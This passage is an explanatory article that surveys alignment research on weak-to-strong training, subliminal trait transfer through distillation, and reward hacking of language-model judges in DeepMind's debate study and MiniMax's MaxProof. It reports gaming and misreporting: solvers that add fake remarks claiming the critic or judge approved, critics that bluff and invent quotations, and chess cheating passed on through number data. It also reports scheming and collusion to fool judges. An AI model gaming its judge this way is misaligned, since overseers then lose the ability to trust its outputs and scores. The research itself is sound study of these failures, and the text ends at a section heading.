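Weak-to-strong training rewards a student only for agreeing with its teacher, yet the student can end up more accurate than the teacher. The usual explanation is that the student already knows a lot about the task. Suppose a weak teacher labels any hotel review containing the word "great" as positive, including one that calls the hotel a great disappointment. A large student model can already tell whether a review is favourable. Most of the labels match that distinction, so the student first learns to label reviews that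 way. With enough training, it may learn that the word "great" predicts the labels even better.

EleutherAI compares this to a Bayesian learner that starts out favouring the truth and sees evidence for the teacher's rule. Suppose 10% of the teacher's labels are wrong. An ideal learner could explain the labels as correct except for random mistakes, or as the output of the teacher's own rule. Each label favours the teacher's rule by an average of

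−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

After 10,000 labels, that adds up to about 4,700 bits. A learner that prefers short explanations will adopt the teacher's rule if describing it takes fewer than 4,700 extra bits compared with describing the truth. The rule about the word "great" takes far fewer than that. Describing the quirks of a whole neural network might take many more, and scattered errors like those Möhn injected follow no rule.

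The 2023 experiments show a similar pattern in real models, which aren't ideal learners. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR on language questions by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires knowing the correct answers. Larger students also repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

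Burns and colleagues got better results by training the student partly on its own predictions. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In EleutherAI's version of the method, the target is the average of the teacher's label and the student's current answer. If the teacher gives a review a 70% chance of being positive and the student currently answers "negative", the target for "positive" drops to 35%.

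Several methods the Claude agents found work on the same principle. One kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the questions, and reached a PGR of 0.75. The method that failed on code relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

A student therefore corrects its teacher best on subjects it already understands, when the teacher's mistakes are hard to predict and training doesn't go on too long. These conditions keep r, the share of the overseer's mistakes that the student repeats, low. They may become harder to meet. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they might learn human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 learned a small model's. The large models in their experiments may also have seen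 similar questions, with good answers, in their original training data.

Relying on the student's own opinions also risks pulling it away from the task. EleutherAI had a trained student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The group expected that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever answers came most naturally to it, even if they were unrelated to the task.

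### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can pass on more than mistakes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love an animal, such as cats. This model is the teacher.
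2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction about cats, trains on what remains.
5. The researchers ask this student what its favourite animal is.

When Nief and colleagues used wolves, the share of answers that mentioned them rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the most favourable standard set-up. The share fell to about 13% when they left out the general instruction ("You are a helpful assistant") that the student had seen during training. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers often train in place of the whole model. Very large adapters produced almost no effect, and training all the model's weights produced none.

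*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a student can pick up a preference from numbers its teacher wrote. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. The shift makes the teacher favour cats when asked about animals and slightly changes which numbers it writes. The student learns a similar shift because it helps to predict those numbers, and so comes to favour cats too. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the transfer almost disappeared. Instructions that a vector couldn't reproduce did not pass to the student.

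Only a small part of the data seems to pass on a teacher's traits. At most points in a sequence, a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write the same next token. Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer depends on the few tokens where the teachers would differ. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens per sequence carried about two thirds of the difference in likelihood between owl-loving and neutral instructions.

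A liking for owls is a modest trait, but the student may not have learned even that. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that these experiments can't distinguish a student that prefers owls from one that has only become more likely to mention them. The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), where teachers had favourite colours, students often became more likely to name related colours as well.

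Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, therefore tested skills and behaviour:

| What the teacher had | What the student trained on | Original model | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at counting letters | Answers to unrelated requests | 27.3% correct | 95.2% | 59.8% |
| A habit of answering in French when the prompt contains a woman's name | Number sequences | – | 95.5% of such prompts | 23.5% |
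| A tendency to cheat at chess | Number sequences | 10.9% of games | nearly all games | 58.3% |

The student with the French habit never answered in French when the prompt contained a man's name or no name, so it had learned the condition as well as the behaviour. In the chess experiment, the model played through a computer environment against an opponent it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. Students of ordinary teachers cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

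Students never matched their teachers, and the size of the effect varied considerably with the setup. In the French and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the tokens it wrote. The French habit also transferred to students trained only on numbers the teacher wrote, but this took 50 times as many sequences and produced a weaker effect.

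### How much depends on a shared starting model

If Blank and colleagues' explanation is right, transfer should be weak between different models, because they represent cats in different ways. Their measurements support this. Applying OLMo's steering vector made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait. Dubiński and colleagues also found that letter counting did not transfer from Qwen to a Nemotron model. The Nemotron student got 9.5% right, compared with 9.3% for a control, although it could learn to count letters from direct training.

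Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning depends strongly, but not entirely, on the teacher and student starting as the same model. Across many experiments with small Pythia models, they counted the students that gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than every control student did. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students met this standard, and the median increase in the animal's probability among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% met it, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

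They also saw transfer when they trained all of a small model's weights, so the effect can't come only from adapters, contrary to what Nief and colleagues had concluded. It may still be much weaker in ordinary training than in experiments designed to find it.

Using different models gave little protection when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, including animal names. Removing those names from the calculation sharply reduced transfer.

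Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that harmful behaviour can spread in a similar way. They trained a teacher to give bad advice, then had it score each token that a student wrote in reply to harmless prompts. The student received no text from the teacher, yet it became more misaligned than students trained on the teacher's replies. Teacher and student again started from the same model.

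### Copies of the model inside the overseer

Iterated amplification nearly meets the conditions under which subliminal learning is strongest, because the overseer Amplify(H, X) contains copies of X. Its answers train X itself or a successor that may start from the same base model.

Suppose the helpers have come to favour a particular airline, and H deletes every answer that recommends it. Training on the remaining answers, about passports and the weather, could still pass on the preference, because the helpers wrote those too. H can't find the problem by reading more carefully, because each of these answers is correct, and a vote among the copies wouldn't find it either.

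The trait might fade over several rounds if each student starts from a model without it. In the French experiment, the student acquired about a quarter of its teacher's habit. If every round passed on a quarter, the habit would appear in about 6% of the relevant prompts after two rounds and 1.4% after three. In the 2018 puzzle experiments, however, X trained continuously while its own copies helped to produce the data. The copies' data would not have weakened a trait already in X, since the copies had the same trait.

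H could weaken the signal by writing the final answer in their own words, which should remove many of the tokens that carry the trait. But in practice, engineers would want a model such as H′ to write most of the answers. They could also start the helpers and the student from different base models and pass only written text between them. Judging by the results with Pythia and Nemotron, this should remove most of the effect, though not necessarily all.

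None of this applies directly to training against an overseer that gives each answer a single score. The teachers in the experiments by Askin and colleagues supplied a number for every token, which gives the student far more information about the teacher. A biased overseer can still teach its bias through single scores, but only if the bias affects which answers it prefers.

### Distillation as a filter for unwanted traits

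Yudkowsky worried that an inexact copy of a person might keep their skill but lose their good intentions. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, considers the possibility that a copy of a dangerous model could have the model's skill without its bad intentions.

Suppose a company has trained a capable model by reinforcement learning on tasks where it often cheated, and now suspects that the model is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The company has good reason to trust the base model from before that training, and could train it to imitate the capable model's work. This would take far less compute than repeating the reinforcement learning.

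Training a new model on the capable model's demonstrations would also give the company more control over the data. During the original training, the company had to use whichever tasks taught the model most, even if many of the successful attempts involved some cheating. Once it has the capable model, it can choose which tasks the model demonstrates, train the model not to cheat on them, and discard any demonstrations that look suspicious. If the capable model's scheming came from being rewarded for cheating, the new model might learn the skill without learning to scheme.

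A more speculative hope is that the new model would only predict what a schemer would do, without having a consistent aim of its own. If so, further training to imitate people or a weaker trusted model might replace that behavior fairly easily.

Redwood Research calls such techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and lists several ways they could fail. The demonstrations might contain sabotage too subtle to detect, especially if they have to include research on AI safety. Even if none of them are bad, they might contain so much information about the original model that training on them recreates its internal structure and its scheming. Training any sufficiently capable model might also tend to produce a schemer, in which case copying would not help.

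Subliminal learning makes the second worry more concrete. Distilling back into the original base model requires the fewest resources, but it also gives teacher and student the same starting point. In the chess experiment, number sequences alone passed on about half of the teacher's additional tendency to cheat, so the student cheated less than the teacher but much more than the original model. Dubiński and colleagues add that real distillation data would be larger and more varied, and might overlap with the unwanted behaviour, all of which could strengthen the transfer. Askin and colleagues cite work on production training in which removing the episodes of cheating did not remove the resulting misalignment.

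Some evidence suggests that good training can repair a copy afterwards. Askin and colleagues took models they had made misaligned and trained them on good answers from a single kind of task, which usually reduced harmful answers to almost none, even on other tasks. However, their models gave bad answers openly, while a scheming model would have a reason to give good answers on the test whether or not the training had repaired it.

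Redwood Research also suggests using the copying process to look for sabotage. Partway through training, the new model may understand what is wrong with a demonstration before it has become misaligned enough to lie about it. Engineers could question the model at that stage, and prolong the stage by training on the most suspicious demonstrations last.

### A teacher that is stronger than its student

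The weak-to-strong results apply only partly to amplification, because an amplified overseer is supposed to be better than the model it trains. With a stronger teacher, performance gap recovered (PGR) can give worse students higher scores. Suppose an overseer is right 95% of the time, while the student could reach at most 90% if it trained on correct answers. A student that reaches 88% has a PGR of (88 − 95) / (90 − 95), or 1.4, but one that reaches only 85% has a PGR of 2. In this case, it is more informative to measure how far the student falls short of the teacher.

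There is also less reason to expect the student to correct its teacher's mistakes. GPT-4 could avoid many of the mistakes of the small model that taught it because it had learned things the small model hadn't. The copies of X inside an amplified overseer have the same gaps in their knowledge as X, so nothing X has learned will contradict their mistakes when X is trained on them.

X may still correct some of H's mistakes, such as combining good subanswers badly or misjudging a subject on which X is more accurate. Burns and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, since amplification is meant to improve the labels and weak-to-strong training is meant to learn more from imperfect ones. But a method that encourages a student to rely on its own judgments will help only where those judgments are better than the teacher's. If the overseer is stronger, the same method would make the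 student keep mistakes that the overseer had correctly marked as wrong.

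## Mathematics models trained against a language-model judge, with and without debate

A model that copies its overseer may repeat the overseer's mistakes, but training on the overseer's scores, unlike copying, rewards the model for finding new ones. In 2026, two companies published detailed accounts of this happening to models that learned mathematics from a language-model judge. Google DeepMind tried adding an opponent that criticises each solution, while MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, rebuilt its judge.

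### Why train on scores if copying is safer

Christiano's case against relying on imitation was mostly about amplified overseers. The overseer becomes more capable with every round, but the model copying it has a limited size and eventually can't reproduce what it does. Imitation then gives the model the wrong incentive. Suppose the overseer proves some type of theorem with a long argument 95% of the time and a short one 5% of the time, and the model can master only the short one. A model trained to imitate will use the short argument 5% of the time and otherwise write a bad copy of the long one, whereas a model rewarded for correct proofs will use the short argument whenever it works.

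A reader asked Christiano what would stop reinforcement learning from exploiting a flaw in the overseer's judgment, since with enough computation it would eventually find one. Christiano suggested keeping the trained model close to one that only tries to imitate. One way to do this is to penalise KL divergence from the imitator, though Cohen and colleagues found this penalty unreliable when the imitator is unsure. Another is quantilising, which means drawing many outputs from the imitator and picking one at random from, say, the best-scoring 1%. No output then becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was from the imitator, so an exploit that the imitator would produce once in a million answers appears at most once in 10,000.

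Christiano thought such limits were tricky but might help. He was more concerned that developers need to close the holes anyway. Searching many actions for the highest-rated one works well, and a system that can't do this after deployment will struggle to compete. People in an amplified system also search for good plans, so holes in their judgment cause trouble even without reinforcement learning.

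The reader replied that a search run by the overseer is probably safer, because the overseer knows the situation and can choose how many options to test and avoid ones likely to fool it. With reinforcement learning, engineers have to set the limits in advance. Christiano mostly hoped to fix the weaknesses through security amplification, his proposal for making inputs that fool the overseer rarer. But he had written that this removes only the weaknesses that come from the human, not those that training introduces.

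### Goodhart's law in numbers

A simple calculation shows how selection by score separates score from quality. Suppose the quality of a model's outputs follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's error follows the same distribution and is independent of quality, and

score = quality + error.

Engineers generate 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average. The winner's quality is therefore about 1.8, while a perfect judge would have found an output with a quality of about 2.5.

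More generally, the winner's expected quality is ρ times that of the output a perfect judge would pick, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality (about 0.71 here). *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) checked this formula with 20,000 simulated trials for each setting. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 outputs, the imperfect judge achieved 50.2% of a perfect judge's gain. Under these assumptions, a poor judge reduces the gain from selection, but choosing from more outputs always improves expected quality.

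That changes when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The highest score then tends to go to the output with the largest error, and that output may be no better than average. As an extreme case, suppose one output in a thousand contains a trick that gets the highest score whatever its quality, and the judge scores all other outputs as before.

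| Outputs to choose from | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality when one output in 1,000 contains the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The trick appears in fewer than one in ten batches of 100 outputs and does little harm there, but in a batch of 10,000 it is almost certain to appear and be selected. Engineers who tested this judge on a few hundred ordinary outputs would probably find nothing wrong with it.

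Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because each time the trick succeeds, the model becomes more likely to use it in the next batch, as with the exaggerated sea views. A judge that checks only part of an answer creates the same problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a task in which a model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checks only the last pair, so the reward does not favour learning the first five replacements. Each digit is 1 or 2, so 1,024 answers earn full reward and only one is right.

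### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured this pattern in language models several years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more judgments than they could afford to collect from people, so they used one reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained other reward models on its preferences and used these proxies to improve a language model, either by reinforcement learning or by choosing the best of n outputs. They could then check against the gold model when a higher proxy score no longer meant better answers.

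They tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting policy. If the starting model gives an output y the probability π₀(y) and the trained model gives it π(y), the KL divergence K is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's outputs. Choosing the best of 100 outputs moves K to about 3.6. With d = √K, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

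where R is the improvement over the start and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. At first, the gold score rises roughly in proportion to d. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back where it began when d is e times as large, or about 2.7 times. In terms of K, a model that has moved about 7.4 times as far as it had at the peak has lost all of its improvement.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation still occurs without a separate reward model to score answers. Direct alignment algorithms train the language model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and their results, as judged by GPT-4, also rose and then fell. The formula fitted these results much better than a quadratic curve in K, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. A correction that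 discouraged long answers didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

The location of the peak is also hard to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find a clear law for its effect. Engineers without a gold standard therefore can't simply calculate when to stop.

### How Google DeepMind set up its experiment

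*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent could prevent the fall. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model provides the reward. The study used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. The judge-based runs used these answers to measure how far the judge had been misled, but not to set the reward.

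The model being trained was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back from training. The larger model started slightly below that but passed it after a little training, so a weaker model was soon judging a stronger one.

The experiment compared three sources of reward:

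- **Judge alone.** The solver writes a solution. The judge reads it and decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Debate.** A critic reads the solution and argues against it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads both and decides whether the solver's answer is correct.
- **Correct answers.** A program compares the solver's answer with the known one. This shows roughly how well the model could do with a reliable reward.

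The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The same model played solver and critic, with different instructions for each, and trained on both roles at once. In either role, it could reason before writing, and neither the judge nor the other player saw that reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if verdicts have no connection to correctness. Ordinary accuracy can look good even when the judge accepts nearly everything. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 74 of those and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 79% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.34. Kenton and colleagues counted a fall in this coefficient during training as reward hacking,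 their term for overseer exploitation.

### What the solver learned without a critic

With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy on the held-out problems peaked and then fell. The judge's coefficient fell steadily. The solver learned to write confidently, skip steps and claim that a problem was flawed. It also learned to insert comments that sounded like the judge or an opponent approving the solution. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

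In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type it after some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. After its answer, the solver added that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the solution easy to follow, although this run had no critic. The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted 128.

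Exploits of this kind spread easily because they work on almost any question. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised, and the gap was smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. A remark that flatters the judge can help on both geometry and algebra problems, while a technique for solving one often doesn't help with the other. Training on even a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect how the model behaves on many others.

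### How much of the gap debate recovered

Accuracy rose more slowly with debate than without it. Half of each batch trained the critic, and the learning rate was a quarter as high to keep training stable with two players. But accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it, and the judge's coefficient took much longer to fall.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
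|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.30% |

The gap in the reported result runs from the peak with the judge alone to the peak with correct answers. Debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of it. Burns and colleagues measured performance gap recovered from the weak supervisor's own accuracy. On that scale, starting from the judge's 66.7%, training with the judge alone recovered about 56% and debate about 76%. The solver learned quite a lot of mathematics from a weaker judge before it began to exploit it.

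The 45% is also imprecise, because the upper end point comes from a single run. If its true value were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak of the two judge-based methods, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. They counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, although attempts at a hard problem tend to all fail.

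The comparison of peaks probably understates the practical benefit of debate. As in weak-to-strong training, engineers can find the peak only if they know the correct answers, and then they could have used those answers as the reward. Without the answers, they might train too long and end up well below 72.6%. Training too long did much less damage with debate.

### What the critic changes

With the judge alone, the solver looks for a solution a that makes J(Q, a) as high as possible. In debate, a critic adds a comment c that is meant to make the score as low as possible. If the critic played perfectly, the solver would be maximising

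min over c of J(Q, a, c),

the score that a solution keeps after the most damaging criticism. Suppose a wrong solution full of confident claims wins seven of the eight verdicts when the judge reads it alone, while a plain correct one wins six. The critic points to the false step in the wrong solution, which now wins only two. Against the correct solution it has only quibbles, and that solution still wins five. The solver now earns more for being right.

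In one debate, the solver had to minimise an expression in three variables. It derived a condition that the variables must satisfy and took the lowest value allowed by that condition as the minimum. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that no positive real numbers reach this value, because the solver's equation would then have one real root instead of the required three. The judge ruled against the solver.

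The critic also has to improve along with the solver. In preliminary runs, critics that didn't train performed about as well as the judge alone, or worse. A fixed critic is effectively part of the judge, and the solver can learn which tricks it misses. A critic in training earns reward for exposing each new trick, at least if it can find and explain it.

Two other remedies failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions sped up the exploitation, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring the solver to write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that following the formatting rules left the model with less capacity for the mathematics.

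In a post also titled "Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF", Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case possible, whether or not it is true. It is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as training produces a solver that gives correct answers. Critics in some runs were told to confirm correct solutions, but their reward depended on the solver losing, and they learned the same adversarial habits as critics without that instruction.

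### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can also win by fooling the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. If the solver loses whatever it writes, its reward no longer depends on whether it is right. Word limits fixed this, but the critic still used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of some "irrefutable" flaw. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short word limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

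A weaker judge made the problem worse. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. When the solver could reply to the criticism, training with the weakened judge produced a solver almost as accurate as ordinary debate did with the normal judge. The extra turn brought no improvement with the normal judge. In its replies, the solver also used capitals and made accusations of its own.

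Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both players try as hard as they can to win, which the experiment largely took for granted. Models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't collude and training them to compete. As a mild test, the experimenters instructed solvers to give wrong answers and, in one set-up, also told critics to mislead the judge. Training on reward overcame the instruction to the solvers, whose accuracy recovered to about the usual peak, although the misled judge became less reliable. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than an aim learned in earlier training, so the test gives little evidence about models that have learned such an aim.

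### What debate left unrecovered

Debate levelled off about 2.6 percentage points below training on correct answers, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. One of their experiments suggests the judge may be part of the reason. They kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it made slow progress when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The model could recognise many mistakes but had trouble convincing the judge of them, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because they rarely changed.

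Using one model as both solver and critic may also have reduced accuracy somewhat, since training one role can interfere with the other. The solver and critic seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training. Kenton and colleagues checked this by pairing solvers and critics from slightly different stages of the run. These pairings can show progress that is not visible in ordinary results when both roles improve at the same rate.

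### Tasks without an answer key

Mathematics gave the judge an advantage it wouldn't have elsewhere, because the judge could sometimes work out the answer itself and compare. Disputes about a proof step also usually have a definite answer. If the question is whether an economic policy is wise, both sides may have plausible arguments and no calculation can settle the matter, so it is harder to tell a sound criticism from a persuasive one.

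But mathematics also made part of the judge's job harder. The rules tied the verdict to the final answer, and a flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so even after finding a flaw the judge might have to solve the problem again. On a task where developers care about the reasoning itself, one clear mistake could settle the debate. The accuracy figures are also based on final answers, so they don't show whether the solver's arguments were sound.

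The researchers also relied on the answer key when designing the experiment. They never used it to reward the solver in debate, but they used it to find that accuracy collapsed without a word limit and recovered with one. A team training a model to give policy advice would see the critic win more often, but might not know whether the advice had become worse or the criticism better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful model that is kept out of training. This could reveal exploitation of a small judge, but the larger model would miss any mistakes it shares with the judge.

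It is also unclear how the result would change with a bigger gap in ability between the judge and the solver. The two came from the same family of models and had similar training. Kenton and colleagues think this could resemble future practice, if developers use each generation of AI systems to train the next. The setup is less like a human judging a system far more capable than any person. Concurrent work with other models, by contrast, found that solvers became more accurate while critics increasingly exploited the judge.

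### MaxProof and the exploits its judge missed

A program can't check a proof written in ordinary language by comparing a final number, so proofs are a step closer to tasks without an answer key. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how MiniMax trained its M3 model to write proofs. The model's reward for each proof is a score from 0 to 7 given by a generative verifier, a language model that explains its assessment before giving a mark. The verifier compares the proof with a marking scheme derived from a human solution.

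In an earlier attempt, with the M2 series of models, MiniMax used a single verifier. Scores rose for several hundred rounds of training and everything looked healthy. On closer inspection, the model had found four ways to please the verifier:

- Proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, which made them more likely to contain the points in the marking scheme and made gaps harder to notice.
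- Most proofs came to follow a template with numbered steps and a section called "Verification", even where it made no mathematical sense.
- Phrases such as "it can be shown" replaced the hardest parts of the argument.
- The model learned the particular verifier's tastes, including which errors it tended to forgive.

MiniMax's own report, *MaxProof*, measures the training verifier's false positives by comparing its scores with those of an independent scorer. A proof counts as a false positive if the verifier gives it at least 70% of full marks and the independent scorer gives it at most 30%. The share of such proofs rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. The independent scorer may have made mistakes too, and these figures leave out any bad proofs that both scored highly.

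MiniMax concluded that testing a verifier on a fixed set of proofs isn't enough. The original verifier could have done well on proofs the model wrote before training and still failed on those it wrote afterwards. The company now also monitors signs of drift, such as length, repeated openings and the use of templates. Opening a proof with "We are given" has no obvious connection with better mathematics, but the share of proofs that did so rose from about 10% at the start of the M2 run to 90% by the end.

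### How MiniMax repaired the verifier

For M3, Chen and colleagues put each proof through four stages. Simple rules give a zero to empty, repetitive or overlong proofs. Another model then rewrites the rest in a standard format, removing fixed openings and section headings. Three judges score the result, two using the marking scheme and one looking for errors without it. The reward is the lowest of the three scores.

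Taking the lowest score rejects some good proofs to keep out bad ones. If each of the three judges passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent, all three would pass about 73% of correct proofs but only 0.1% of wrong ones. Chen and colleagues accept this because losing one good proof among many rarely hurts the model, whereas a bad proof with a high score teaches it to repeat the mistake. The lowest score removes a trick that fools one judge but not one that fools all three, and the judges are language models, which often make the same mistakes.

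The training method also made small scoring errors more dangerous. It scores a group of proofs for the same problem and adjusts the model according to

(score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four proofs score 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1, the last gets a value of about 1.7, the same as if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 7. A tenth of a mark, which may be noise, can therefore influence training as much as the difference between a failed proof and a perfect one. MiniMax now ignores groups in which the scores are almost identical.

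These repairs target exploits that people had already found. DeepMind's critic can in principle respond to a new exploit before anyone notices it, but the critic may also exploit the judge. MiniMax's judges are not rewarded based on the result, although a model could still learn the weaknesses they share over a longer run. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model will learn the weaknesses of any fixed source of reward under strong enough optimisation.

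*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) takes a third approach and also trains the model to assess its own proofs. When asked to write a proof and check it in the same answer, the model tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier did not. Training therefore rewards the self-assessment separately, based on the verifier's rating of its quality. MiniMax decided against this approach because its earlier models weren't good enough at checking proofs.

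### The contest results

MiniMax then combined the model with a search. M3 writes 32 proofs and checks each one four times, again keeping the lowest score. For up to ten rounds, it takes four of the best proofs and tries both to repair each one and to rewrite it using a different approach. It stops early if two proofs get full marks, since one perfect score might be a mistake. A series of direct comparisons then determines the final proof. With this search, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, both above the threshold for a human gold medal.

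These scores show that a model trained on a fallible verifier can write very good proofs. They are weaker evidence about the repair, because M3 also had a different base model and a powerful search. According to an AI-written summary from Engineer's Codex, M3 scored 27 and 26 on the same contests without the search. Repeating the false-positive measurement on the M3 run would test the new verifier more directly.

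The search also selects from as many as 112 proofs using an imperfect judge, as in the Goodhart example. The judge is M3 itself, which MiniMax trained to reproduce the repaired verifier's criticisms and verdicts because calling several outside models for every proof would be too slow. Any distillation error affects which proofs are selected, and the four checks may all miss the same flaw because M3 makes all of them. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about trained verifiers. Reinforcement learning improved its verifiers' results on judging proofs but didn't make them more precise at accepting solutions with correct final answers, which suggests that they often rewarded style or procedure over valid mathematics.

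M3 also learned to repair proofs by training on examples that the same verifier had approved. Chen and colleagues kept a repaired proof only if the verifier found no errors in it, which removes failures that the verifier can detect. But if the verifier consistently accepts a certain kind of gap, proofs with that gap pass during the first stage of training, enter the examples of successful repairs, and survive the final search.

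## Debaters selected or trained to win before a fixed judge

A model that faces the same judge every time can win more often by finding better answers or by learning which mistakes that judge accepts. Without an opponent, persuasion can account for the whole improvement. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) gave small Qwen3 models school maths problems and rewarded answers that the models themselves judged correct. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled models from other developers, and a panel of models from three families accepted 55% of them. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, and Zhou had left room for a large gap by suppressing the models' reasoning.

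*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early sign that an opponent might help. Judges of reading-comprehension debates became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win, but training models to persuade a judge unopposed brought no such gain. These debaters argued for assigned answers. In the 2026 experiments, a proposer writes its own answer and a critic responds, so researchers can also measure whether the proposals improve, which are the only part users would see.

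### Best-of-n as a dose of optimisation

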